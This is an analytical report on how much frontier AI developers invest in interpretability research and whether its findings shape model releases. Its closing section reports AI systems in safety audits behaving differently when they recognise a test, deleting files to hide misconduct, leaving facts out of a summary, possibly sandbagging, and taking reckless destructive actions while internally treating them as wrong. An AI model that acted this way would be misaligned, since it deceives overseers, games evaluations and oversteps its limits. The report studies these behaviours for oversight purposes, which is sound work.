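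Finke also suggested that the fall could have a more innocent explanation, because Anthropic's commercial teams, such as the one behind its programming tool Claude Code, may have started publishing more. If a company goes from 8 safety posts out of 10 to 12 out of 20, it has published 50% more safety posts, but their share of the total has dropped from 80% to 60%.

Readers of the study raised three objections. The most damaging to the Anthropic result is that Finke's program covered the company's main research pages but not its separate alignment site, which has many safety posts that appear nowhere else. One reader asked Claude for examples and got 15, mostly from 2025, the year the safety share had fallen furthest. If the main pages had 30 posts that year and 12 were about safety, the share would be 40%. Adding 12 safety posts from the alignment site would raise it to 57%. Finke agreed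 that he would need to make a second version.

At least one of the missing items is interpretability research. In "Activation Oracles", from December 2025, Anthropic trained language models to answer questions about their own activations. The interpretability team also lists the paper on its own site, according to RSS Parrot, but a program that reads only the main research pages would miss it.

The second objection is that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models. These papers increase its total and reduce the share about safety, even if its Gemini staff divide their time exactly as Anthropic's staff do. Finke warned against comparing the companies closely, because listing a paper in an index takes less effort than putting a post on the company's front page. A fairer comparison would include only research on language models.

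The third objection applies to all three companies. A reader argued that the important figure is the share of frontier language-model research that concerns safety, and that nobody can calculate it from public data because companies publish so little of their capability research. Finke asked whether successful results wouldn't be published after about six months. The reader replied that companies rarely share anything that helps improve their best models.

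If that is right, the published share of safety research overstates the real share by an amount that outsiders can't estimate. The published share would also rise if a company stopped publishing its capability research, even if it started no new safety projects. This may explain part of OpenAI's increase.

The study also has no category for interpretability. Titles in the field are often opaque, which gives a classifier little basis for labelling the papers "safety" rather than "other". Interpretability research could therefore grow while the measured safety share fell.

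Anthropic sorts its research posts by team. In late November 2026, its site listed 35 posts for interpretability, 50 for alignment, 38 for the Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), 30 each for engineering and societal impacts, 28 for economics and 20 for science. If each post belongs to only one team, interpretability accounts for 15% of the 231. The counts combine all years, so they can't show whether that share is rising or falling.

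### Interpretability research per model release

The calculation itself is simple:

ratio = interpretability items published in a period ÷ models released in the same period

The figures below use the example of Anthropic, which dates both its interpretability articles and its launches. They depend on two counting rules, each with a strict and a broad version.

The research count uses the list of articles on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, as relayed by RSS Parrot up to 28 July 2026. The broad rule counts every entry. The strict rule leaves out *Circuits Updates*, one visualisation tool, and anything described as a note, an update or thoughts. There is a good case for leaving these out, because Der and colleagues published their 2026 note in a collection that includes minor points the team is unlikely ever to write a paper about.

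The model releases are taken from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), written for programmers, and its *Release notes* (2026), written for users of its app. Neither goes back to March 2024, when the three Claude 3 models were released, so those are added here. The broad rule counts every model that became generally available. The strict rule leaves out minor updates, meaning versions numbered at most 0.1 above the previous model with the same name. Both rules exclude the Claude Mythos models, which only selected organisations can use. Claude Fable 5 counts once, although Anthropic suspended access in June 2026 and restored it in July.

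| | 2024 | 2025 | 1 January to 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| All research items | 13 | 19 | 6 |
| Models, without minor updates | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| All generally available models | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Dividing each research row by each release row gives four ratios for each period. The ratios are comparable across periods even though the third is shorter, because research and releases are counted over the same months.

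| Research counted | Models counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles | Without minor updates | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Substantial articles | All | 0.17 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| All items | Without minor updates | 2.60 | 3.17 | 2.00 |
| All items | All | 2.17 | 2.71 | 0.86 |

The ratio is highest in 2025 in every row. In 2026 it is higher than in 2024 if only substantial articles count (top row), but lower if everything counts (bottom row), because the team's mix of publications changed. In 2024, the team published eight *Circuits Updates*, three preliminary notes and an essay, but only one substantial article, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. By late July 2026, it had published three substantial articles and two sets of updates. Somebody could therefore choose a row to show either that Anthropic's research was falling behind its releases or the opposite.

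The counts are also so small that a few articles can change the ratios substantially. One more article in 2024 would have doubled that year's strict ratio. Three of the nine articles for 2025, two studies of toy models and a piece on a new kind of transcoder, are arguably closer to notes, although their descriptions don't call them that. Without them, the strict ratio for 2025 drops from 1.5 to 1.0, the same as in 2026.

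#### What counts as a minor update

Including minor updates barely changes the figures for 2024 and 2025, because each had only one. It more than halves the ratio for 2026, because four of that period's seven models (Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were minor updates by this rule.

Companies choose their own version numbers, though, and a small change in the number can accompany a large change in the model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, may be a better guide. It combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic called "an incremental update", scored 144.3, only 1.2 points above Opus 4. Opus 4.6 scored 155.6, almost six points above Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.6 points above Sonnet 4.5. The scores have margins of error several points wide, but counting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6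 as minor releases looks wrong. Counting them as major releases would lower the strict ratio for 2026 from 1.0 to 0.6.

#### Products that aren't models

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic also launched at least four products built on its models: Cowork, which carries out office tasks on a user's computer; an add-in for PowerPoint; Claude Design, for making slides and other visual work; and Claude Tag, for delegating tasks in the messaging app Slack. Adding these to the seven models gives 11 releases, or 0.27 substantial articles per release.

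This total also depends on whether each stage of a product's rollout counts as a release. Cowork could count as one release or four: it appeared as a preview for some subscribers on 12 January, reached more of them on 16 January, became generally available on 9 April and came to the web and mobile phones on 7 July. If every entry in the app's release notes counted, including memory settings and administrator controls, there would be about 40 releases in the seven months, and even the broad research count would equal only 0.15 items per release.

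#### How much faster releases are coming

The ratio of research to releases can fall because research slows or because releases speed up. Anthropic's releases sped up, from one generally available model about every 52 days in 2025 to one about every 30 days in the first part of 2026. According to Anthropic, another five followed between the end of July and 9 November: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

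Research publication slowed at the same time, from one item every 19 days in 2025 (19 items) to one every 35 days in 2026 (six items by 28 July). By the broad count, both changes lowered the ratio. However, the three substantial articles of 2026 were large pieces of work, so the slowdown could reflect more effort on each article.

For the industry as a whole, Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* counts 21 releases by ten companies in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. An AI tool produced this count from a short request and a single online tracker, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, though the upward trend is believable. Anthropic's total only rose from six to seven between 2024 and 2025, so an increase of that size must have come mainly from other companies. Dividing one company's research output by the whole industry's releases would make that output appear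 to shrink when it wasn't shrinking.

### The delay between a model's release and research on it

A ratio gives the same weight to an article about a toy network as to one about a model customers are currently using. Publication lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of interpretability research on it, so it covers only research on released models. The table gives eight examples. Research dates are when the work became public, and release dates are when customers could first use the model.

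| Model | Released | Research | Published | Lag in days | Developer's best model at publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Sparse autoencoder with 16 million features | 6 June 2024 | 450 | No, GPT-4o was out |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 21 May 2024 | 78 | No, Claude 3 Opus was better |
| Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion weights) | 27 June 2024 | Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | 34 | Newest Gemma, but behind Gemini |
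| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 November 2024 | *Circuit Tracing* and its companion | 27 March 2025 | 143 | No, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | 19 December 2025 | 282 | Newest Gemma, but behind Gemini 3 Pro |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Emotion concepts | 2 April 2026 | 185 | No, Opus 4.6 was better |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | 7 May 2026 | 91 | No, Opus 4.7 was out |
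| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Global workspace | 6 July 2026 | 280 | No, Fable 5 was better |

The first two rows show that a lag doesn't measure how fast a research team works. Anthropic published its features for Claude 3 Sonnet 16 days before OpenAI published its features for GPT-4, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that the results were similar. Yet Anthropic's lag is 78 days and OpenAI's is 450, because OpenAI studied a much older model.

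For a family of models, the starting date is also debatable. Google launched the smallest Gemma 2 model on the same day as Gemma Scope, so the lag for that model is zero. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 versions from 270 million to 27 billion weights, according to the automated news site Machine Herald (2026). Google released the first Gemma 3 models in March 2025 but added the 270-million version only in August, so the lag is about nine months for the first models and about four for that version.

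#### Was the model still the best?

None of the eight studies concerned the most capable model its developer had on the market. Two of the Claude models had never been the most capable. Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle model of its family, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small, cheap one. A smaller model is a sensible choice for trying out a new method because it is less expensive to run thousands of times.

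When Sonnet 4.5 came out, it was Anthropic's highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with 146.8 to Opus 4.1's 144.3. Opus 4.5 overtook it 56 days later. Both of the 2026 papers mainly about Sonnet 4.5 appeared long after that.

A "no" in the last column can also mean very little. Opus 4.7 came out 21 days before the paper on natural language autoencoders, but it scored less than a point higher than Opus 4.6, a difference far inside the margin of error. Its release is unlikely to have made the paper's findings obsolete.

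The Gemma models never competed for the top position, so their lags instead measure how long outside researchers had to wait for ready-made tools. The 282-day wait for Gemma 3 was a real delay, but the tools still arrived before Gemma 4 came out in April 2026.

#### What a lag of several months means

A delay matters more when models are replaced quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the capabilities index for about a year from March 2023, longer than any later model. OpenAI's o1 came second, with just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since early 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

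At that rate, the leading model would change about three times in the 143 days between the release of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the circuit-tracing papers, and nearly six times in the 280-day lag for the workspace paper. Of the eight lags in the table, only the 34-day lag for Gemma 2 is shorter than seven weeks. If a company began studying the world's best model on its launch day and published six months later, that model would usually no longer be the best.

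However, these changes of leader are industry-wide and don't show how often one company replaces its own best model. The Decoder also points out that the jumps between leaders have become smaller as well as more frequent, so six changes may amount to less progress than one would expect.

The index itself allows a rough conversion from time to capability. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. So, for a model released since then:

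expected rise in the top score = 14 × lag in days ÷ 365

The formula gives a gap of 5.5 points for the circuit-tracing papers and 10.7 for the workspace paper. The actual gap can be wider if the model under study was already behind when it was released. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 14.2 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5, which is about a year of progress, although the lag was only nine months. Most of the extra gap existed when Sonnet 4.5 came out, about three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5. The formula doesn't apply to the GPT-4 study because all 450 days of its lag fell before September 2024, when the faster rise began.

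A gap in test scores between two models doesn't show how much they differ internally. The newer model might use the same circuits and have more of them, or it might solve the same problems in another way. Lindsey's remark that Claude Mythos 5.2 can do much more without writing out its steps is a reason to check whether findings about multi-step reasoning in Sonnet 4.5 still apply. Checking requires repeating the experiment on the newer model, which only Anthropic can do for Claude.

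#### How long customers went on using the model

Research on a superseded model can still be useful if people continue to use the model, and Anthropic's retirement dates give some idea of how long they do. Anthropic launched Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and retired it 504 days later, on 21 July 2025. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which studied the model, came out 15% of the way through that period.

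Sonnet 4.5 was available for less time. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 30 November, 427 days after its launch. The emotion paper appeared 43% of the way through that period, eight months before the retirement date, and the workspace paper appeared 66% of the way through, five months before it.

This seems a fairer test than whether the model was still the best. A finding about a flaw in Sonnet 4.5 would still have mattered to its users in July 2026, whatever other models Anthropic was selling by then, but it would have mattered for longer if it had come out in autumn 2025.

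### Why selected cases can't establish a trend

In order of publication, the five lags for Claude models are 78, 143, 185, 91 and 280 days. The dates are correct, but the apparent trend depends on which two lags are compared. The first and last suggest that delays more than tripled in two years, the first and fourth suggest that they hardly changed, and the second and fourth suggest that they got shorter.

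Adding more cases chosen in the same way wouldn't solve the problem, because a model gets into the table only if its developer published a study that names it. Models that nobody has studied are missing, even though they have the longest delays. If a company published a study of one model soon after its release and no studies of its next five models, the table would show only the short lag.

Newer models will also tend to look as though they were studied faster, because the slower studies of them haven't come out yet. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, four days before the list of articles ends, so any study of it on the list must have a lag of four days or less. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku could have a lag of more than 600 days.

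A single paper can also have several different lags if it uses more than one model. The paper on natural language autoencoders used three Claude models, and came out 91 days after the release of Opus 4.6, 204 days after Haiku 4.5 and 549 days after Haiku 3.5. It used Haiku 3.5 for the test with the known hidden flaw, so a rule that measured every paper's lag from its oldest model would misleadingly count this as a delay of a year and a half.

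The publication date also doesn't show when the research took place. The same team examined an early version of Opus 4.6, so at least part of its work probably came before customers had the model. Interpretability results in a system card are published with the model, so their lag is zero. A company could do most of its useful interpretability work before launch and still publish its papers long afterward.

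A sound study would start from a complete list of models rather than a list of papers. The researcher would follow each model from its release until the first qualifying study or a fixed closing date. A model with no study by the closing date would stay in the data, recorded as having gone unstudied for at least the number of days since its release. Medical researchers use this method, called survival analysis, for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. It would show what proportion of each year's models remained unstudied after 100 or 200 days, which would allow a fair comparison between years.

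The researcher would still have to decide whose studies to count. Because Gemma's weights are public, the first study of a Gemma model may well come from a university, which is much less likely for Claude or GPT. Counting only developers' own publications would therefore make open models look less studied than they are.

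## How many people and how much computing power go to interpretability?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't seem to have published current figures for how many people or how much computing power they devote to interpretability. The closest figures cover safety as a whole. A Bloomberg columnist estimated in March 2026 that about 3.4% of the staff at four leading companies work on safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research, but insiders say it never kept that promise. Staffing and computing power reflect a company's priorities more directly than the number of papers it publishes.

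### What the companies said about their teams

For its 2026 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about each team that works mainly on technical safety research, such as mechanistic interpretability. It asked for the team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time technical staff, with each person counted once under their main team. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a staff count.

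| Company | Teams named | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, Frontier Red Team, safeguards "and more" | None given |
| Google DeepMind | No answer appears | None given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | None given |
| OpenAI | Eight "subteams and projects", including mechanistic interpretability and chain-of-thought interpretability | None given |
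| Z.ai | A safety centre for immediate product safety | "10+" |

The companies gave no reason for leaving out the numbers. Google DeepMind's blank answer may be an editing mistake. Under the previous question on the same page, the answer listed as OpenAI's discusses "3.1 Pro", a Google model, and matches Google DeepMind's answer almost word for word.

OpenAI's list doesn't distinguish subteams from projects, so "mechanistic interpretability" could mean a permanent team or a project a few people are working on this year. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a recruitment notice, describes the company's interpretability team as actively growing but doesn't give its size.

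Outsiders sometimes guess a team's size from its research agenda and papers. These guesses can't be used to check publication counts, because they are based on the publications. Author lists have the same problem.

### Olson's estimate of safety staff

The columnist is Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She called her figures a "rough estimate" and thought that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary on a small website, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI:

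373 ÷ 11,000 = 3.4%

Mentat adds that Olson didn't disclose her counting method or define a safety role. The term could cover alignment researchers, people who test models by attacking them, policy staff and the trust-and-safety teams that deal with abuse. Interpretability researchers are presumably a small part of the 373, but the estimate doesn't count them separately.

Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If Olson used those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them. Yet the Future of Life Institute lists 86 safety works for those two companies and 28 for OpenAI. The mismatch may arise because OpenAI's 200 includes many people who protect its products and don't publish, or because the count missed people at the other two.

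Safety's share also depends on which employees are counted. Olson's total of 11,000 employees includes people in sales, law and administration. If half of them were researchers and engineers, and that half included all 373 safety staff, safety's share of the technical staff would be 6.8%.

Her total also went out of date quickly. The table gives the available staff totals for Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2023 figures come from The Information, and the February 2026 figure from another column by Olson, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). The September figure is from Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as reported by the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI's hiring plan is from Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026).

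| Company | Date | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Anthropic | Later in 2023 | 300 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | About 2,000 |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 |
| OpenAI | Later in 2023 | 770 |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 |

If OpenAI carries out its plan, it and Anthropic alone will have more than 13,000 employees. The 3.4% therefore describes early 2026 at best.

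### How a team can double while its share halves

Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees, 20 of whom work on interpretability. Two years later it has 4,000 employees and 40 interpretability researchers:

- The team has doubled, from 20 people to 40.
- Its share of the staff has halved, from 2% to 1%.
- If nobody left, only 20 of the 3,000 new employees, or 0.7%, joined the team.

A company that wanted to look committed would quote the doubling, and a critic would quote the halving. Both would be right.

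A team's new share of company staff is its old share multiplied by the team's growth and divided by the company's growth. Anthropic's staff grew 3.5-fold in 2023, so a team that doubled that year would have lost 43% of its share. At OpenAI, where staff roughly doubled in the same year, such a team would have lost only 3%. Anthropic grew 2.65-fold between February and September 2026, so a team that doubled in that period would have lost about a quarter of its share.

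How much interpretability research a company can do depends more on its number of interpretability researchers than on their share of all staff. The share comes closer to measuring priority, but hiring salespeople for a successful product lowers it even if the company cares just as much about interpretability. Interpretability's share of research staff would be a better measure of priority.

### When headcounts mislead

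Headcount by team is unreliable when a company reorganises or a team changes its research. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Anyone counting by team name would have recorded a fall from about 25 to zero, even if all of them had continued the same research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, so its headcount could stay the same while it did less of the work that strict definitions of mechanistic interpretability cover.

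The wording of the question can also change the answer. According to Tech Brew, when The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on "existential safety", a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." But OpenAI named eight safety groups when the Future of Life Institute asked about "technical AI safety". A headcount based on the representative's reply would have been zero, though the representative may not have recognised the term.

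Headcounts can also miss outside fellows. A fellow on a programme such as MATS may do months of interpretability research under a company employee's supervision without joining the company's payroll. If the company replaced two staff researchers with four fellows, its headcount would fall even though more people were doing the research.

AI agents make comparisons over time even harder. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures come from Anthropic, in a document meant to sell shares, and cover all its engineers. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research. But if interpretability researchers gained even a small part of that increase, a team of ten in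 2026 could run many more experiments than a team of ten in 2024.

As AI agents take over more of the experiments, more of the cost of research moves from payroll to the computing budget, so headcount reflects less of what a company spends.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to find ways to control a future AI smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The promise covered this research in general, with no specific share for interpretability.

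The main account of what happened next is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its computing power through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more between reviews. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

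Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had existed from the beginning.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

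#### What the 20% meant

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, one of Kahn's sources said. The source gave three possible readings:

- 20% in each of the four years;
- 5% a year, adding up to 20%;
- 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the total in the fourth.

Under the last interpretation, 1–2% in the first year would have been consistent with the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, so the team never reached the fourth year.

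The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI gave the team 5% of that amount every year and its total computing power grew tenfold by the fourth year, the team would get 0.5% of the total that year, and OpenAI would still be keeping its promise.

In a letter later in 2024, OpenAI said it had pledged the computing power to AI safety, not to Superalignment in particular. That makes the pledge even harder to check, because "AI safety" could include routine tests of new products. An outsider would need to know the amount secured in July 2023, the amount used since and which projects OpenAI counted. OpenAI has published none of these.

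The pledge shows why staff and computing power need separate measures. The team's roughly 25 members made up at most about 3% of OpenAI's staff, based on its 770 employees in 2023, but the company had promised them 20% of its computing power, a much scarcer resource.

#### After the team

OpenAI merged the team's work into its wider research (Goldman, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would emphasize testing models in development over theoretical work about future ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left by August. He had resigned in April because he lost trust in the company's leaders, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

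OpenAI's publications did not reflect this upheaval at the time. Its sparse autoencoder study of GPT-4 came out on 6 June 2024, about three weeks after the team ended, and the researchers must have done most of the work before then. OpenAI has continued to publish interpretability research, but nobody outside the company knows how many people work on it.

### Later commitments

Since then, no developer seems to have pledged computing power to interpretability, or to safety in general, in a way that outsiders could check. The closest thing is a promise of money that OpenAI cited in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute. The OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit arm, committed to invest at least $1 billion in the 12 months from 24 March 2026. This is the first part of a planned $25 billion for curing disease and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards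 and basic safety research.

The foundation promised to spend a specific amount by a deadline, so its accounts could show whether it did. But the promise doesn't specify how much will go to AI resilience, and the foundation could keep the promise without funding any interpretability research.

Anthropic's prospectus contains much larger commitments, with Mint reporting $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Investors can estimate from that total how much computing power Anthropic has agreed to pay for, but not how much its interpretability team will get.

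### Figures a developer could publish cheaply

Companies already know how many people they employ and which team each one belongs to. OpenAI's quarterly budgets show that at least one of them also tracks computing power by team. A yearly statement could include:

- the number of full-time interpretability staff on a fixed date, beside the totals for research staff and all staff;
- how many people joined the team, left the company or moved to another team;
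- the number of outside fellows and contractors, listed separately;
- the percentage of research computing power that went to interpretability, including the AI agents that run experiments;
- for any pledge, the starting amount, the schedule and the amount used so far.

Secrecy isn't a strong objection to most of this. A percentage wouldn't tell rivals how much computing power a company has, and the staff figure could be a range if the exact number were sensitive. The company would need a few sentences to explain what it counted as interpretability. The computing figure, for example, should leave out probes that monitor customers' conversations, which could use a lot of computing power without producing research.

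## Do interpretability findings affect whether a model is released?

Interpretability findings have influenced how Anthropic trains its models and judges their risks, but no developer seems to have publicly cited one as its reason for stopping a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but the reported reasons concerned the model's behavior in tests rather than its internal workings.

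A company can report an interpretability finding alongside a release, use it to judge how risky the model is, or stop the release because of it. Anthropic has often reported findings alongside its releases and has sometimes used them to judge risk.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5, from question to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the fullest public account of a pre-release audit of a model's internals. Anthropic believed this was the first such audit of a frontier language model.

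The researchers were worried about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. As training went on, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. Models rarely do anything harmful after making such a remark, so a good score might not carry over to real use. Discarding every transcript in which the model mentioned a test would work only if the model always said when it recognised one. The researchers wanted to know whether unspoken recognition also affected its behaviour, and what it would do if they could suppress that recognition.

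To look for changes inside the model, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on a copy saved late in training, then compared each feature's activity in an early copy and in the finished model. Several of the features whose activity increased most on the safety tests represented fake or fictional material. On two of the tests, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased more than any other. For one of these tests, they measured activity only on the prompt, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own comments about being tested.

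A feature can grow without affecting behaviour, so the researchers suppressed 14 patterns of activation that might represent being in a test, one at a time, while the model worked through scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Ten of the patterns were sparse autoencoder features. The researchers made the other four by taking the difference between the activations for two short texts, such as descriptions of an assistant being tested and an assistant having a conversation.

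| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved | Highest rate with a pattern suppressed | Older Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads company emails showing that a compliance scan could uncover its misconduct, and that it could delete the files during maintenance without leaving a record. It normally refuses to delete them, but with one of the patterns suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted them. Its normal refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal.

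Perhaps any strong push on a model's activations makes it misbehave. To check, the researchers suppressed ten random features on the artificial temptations, and the model never misbehaved. This control is the best reason to take the result seriously. Some doubts remain:

- A pattern might combine recognition of tests with something about ethics, in which case suppressing it would weaken both.
- The researchers adjusted the strength of the suppression by hand, looking for the largest effect that didn't garble the model's text.
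- Without any intervention, the features only weakly predicted whether an earlier copy of the model would misbehave, so they explain little of its ordinary behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Even when researchers suppressed the most effective patterns, the finished model behaved no worse than earlier Claude models. They found no evidence of sophisticated deception, but called this part of their work "far from airtight".

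The audit's effect on the release decision is unclear. Anthropic writes in its summary that the testing as a whole informed the deployment, but its detailed explanation of the decision doesn't mention the audit. That explanation is about whether the model's abilities in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and AI research called for stronger protections, which Anthropic based on automated capability tests.

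### What Anthropic changed for Opus 4.5

The clearest effect on a product came two months later. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it removed training material it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 was not trained on scenarios resembling tests designed to elicit serious misbehaviour.

Anthropic might have made this change without the interpretability findings, because Sonnet 4.5's growing habit of mentioning tests was also visible in its text. The change only partly worked. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Suppressing the related patterns affected its behaviour less than in the earlier audit, but the comparison is rough because the two audits used somewhat different patterns and tests.

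Evidence from inside a model can also reassure its developer. In one simulated task, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched for news about mechanistic interpretability. The invented results included a report that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability research during a scandal, and the model wrote a false summary that left this out. The researchers found that a feature they had labelled "holding back true thoughts" was active in cases like this. After also reviewing the training data, they concluded that training against prompt injection had, as a side effect, taught the model to ignore suspicious search results, and that the model had no broader tendency to mislead users.

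That explanation is plausible, and it made the model easier to release. But the people who interpreted the feature work for the company that wanted to sell the model, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to check their interpretation.

Anthropic also relied on interpretability when it rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.5 as low. It considered the recent jump in models' reasoning about being tested the most significant new complication, but argued that it could still assess the risk, partly because of "our increasing use of interpretability". Anthropic doesn't explain how its judgement would have differed without this research.

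A smaller experiment is more directly relevant to the release rules, which depend on capability tests. A model could stay below a threshold by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, the team suppressed Opus 4.5's internal patterns associated with being tested and with refusing requests while it answered biology questions. Its scores didn't change significantly, so the researchers found no sign of sandbagging. Anthropic describes this work as preliminary.

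### Later Claude models

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again ran suppression experiments and compared the model's internals across training. It also estimated how often the model recognised a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features that influenced the model's output. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of online notes on these methods, lists some of the features' labels, including "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

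The table gives four examples of what Anthropic found and what it did next.

| Model | Method | Main finding | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Comparing features across training; suppression | Recognising tests explained part of its good behaviour | Released it and changed the training of Opus 4.5 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | The same, plus monitoring of chosen features | Recognising tests had a weaker effect | Released it and cited interpretability in its risk judgement |
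| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Methods from the Mythos Preview audit | Suppression reportedly increased deception more than in earlier models | Released it |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Analysis of internal representations | Mythos 5 registered some reckless actions as wrong while taking them | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Behavioural tests can reveal the recklessness, but the internal evidence helps to rule out the possibility that the model simply misunderstood the rules. Explaining the rules more clearly won't help much if the model already represents the action as wrong. Such a finding might be expected to delay a launch, but Anthropic judged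 the model's behaviour to be roughly as good as that of Opus 4.8, and better than that of every other earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview.

Three months later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing a series of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The finding about Mythos 5 apparently hadn't changed the official rating. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 despite the higher estimate.

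### Could a finding stop a release?

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allowed interpretability evidence but didn't require it. If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue that the model was either aligned well enough or monitored well enough to keep the risk from misaligned goals acceptable. Interpretability could support the argument about alignment, but good monitoring would also satisfy the requirement. Anthropic decided, partly on the basis of a survey of 18 employees, that Opus 4.5 was below this capability threshold, so it didn't have to make the argument.

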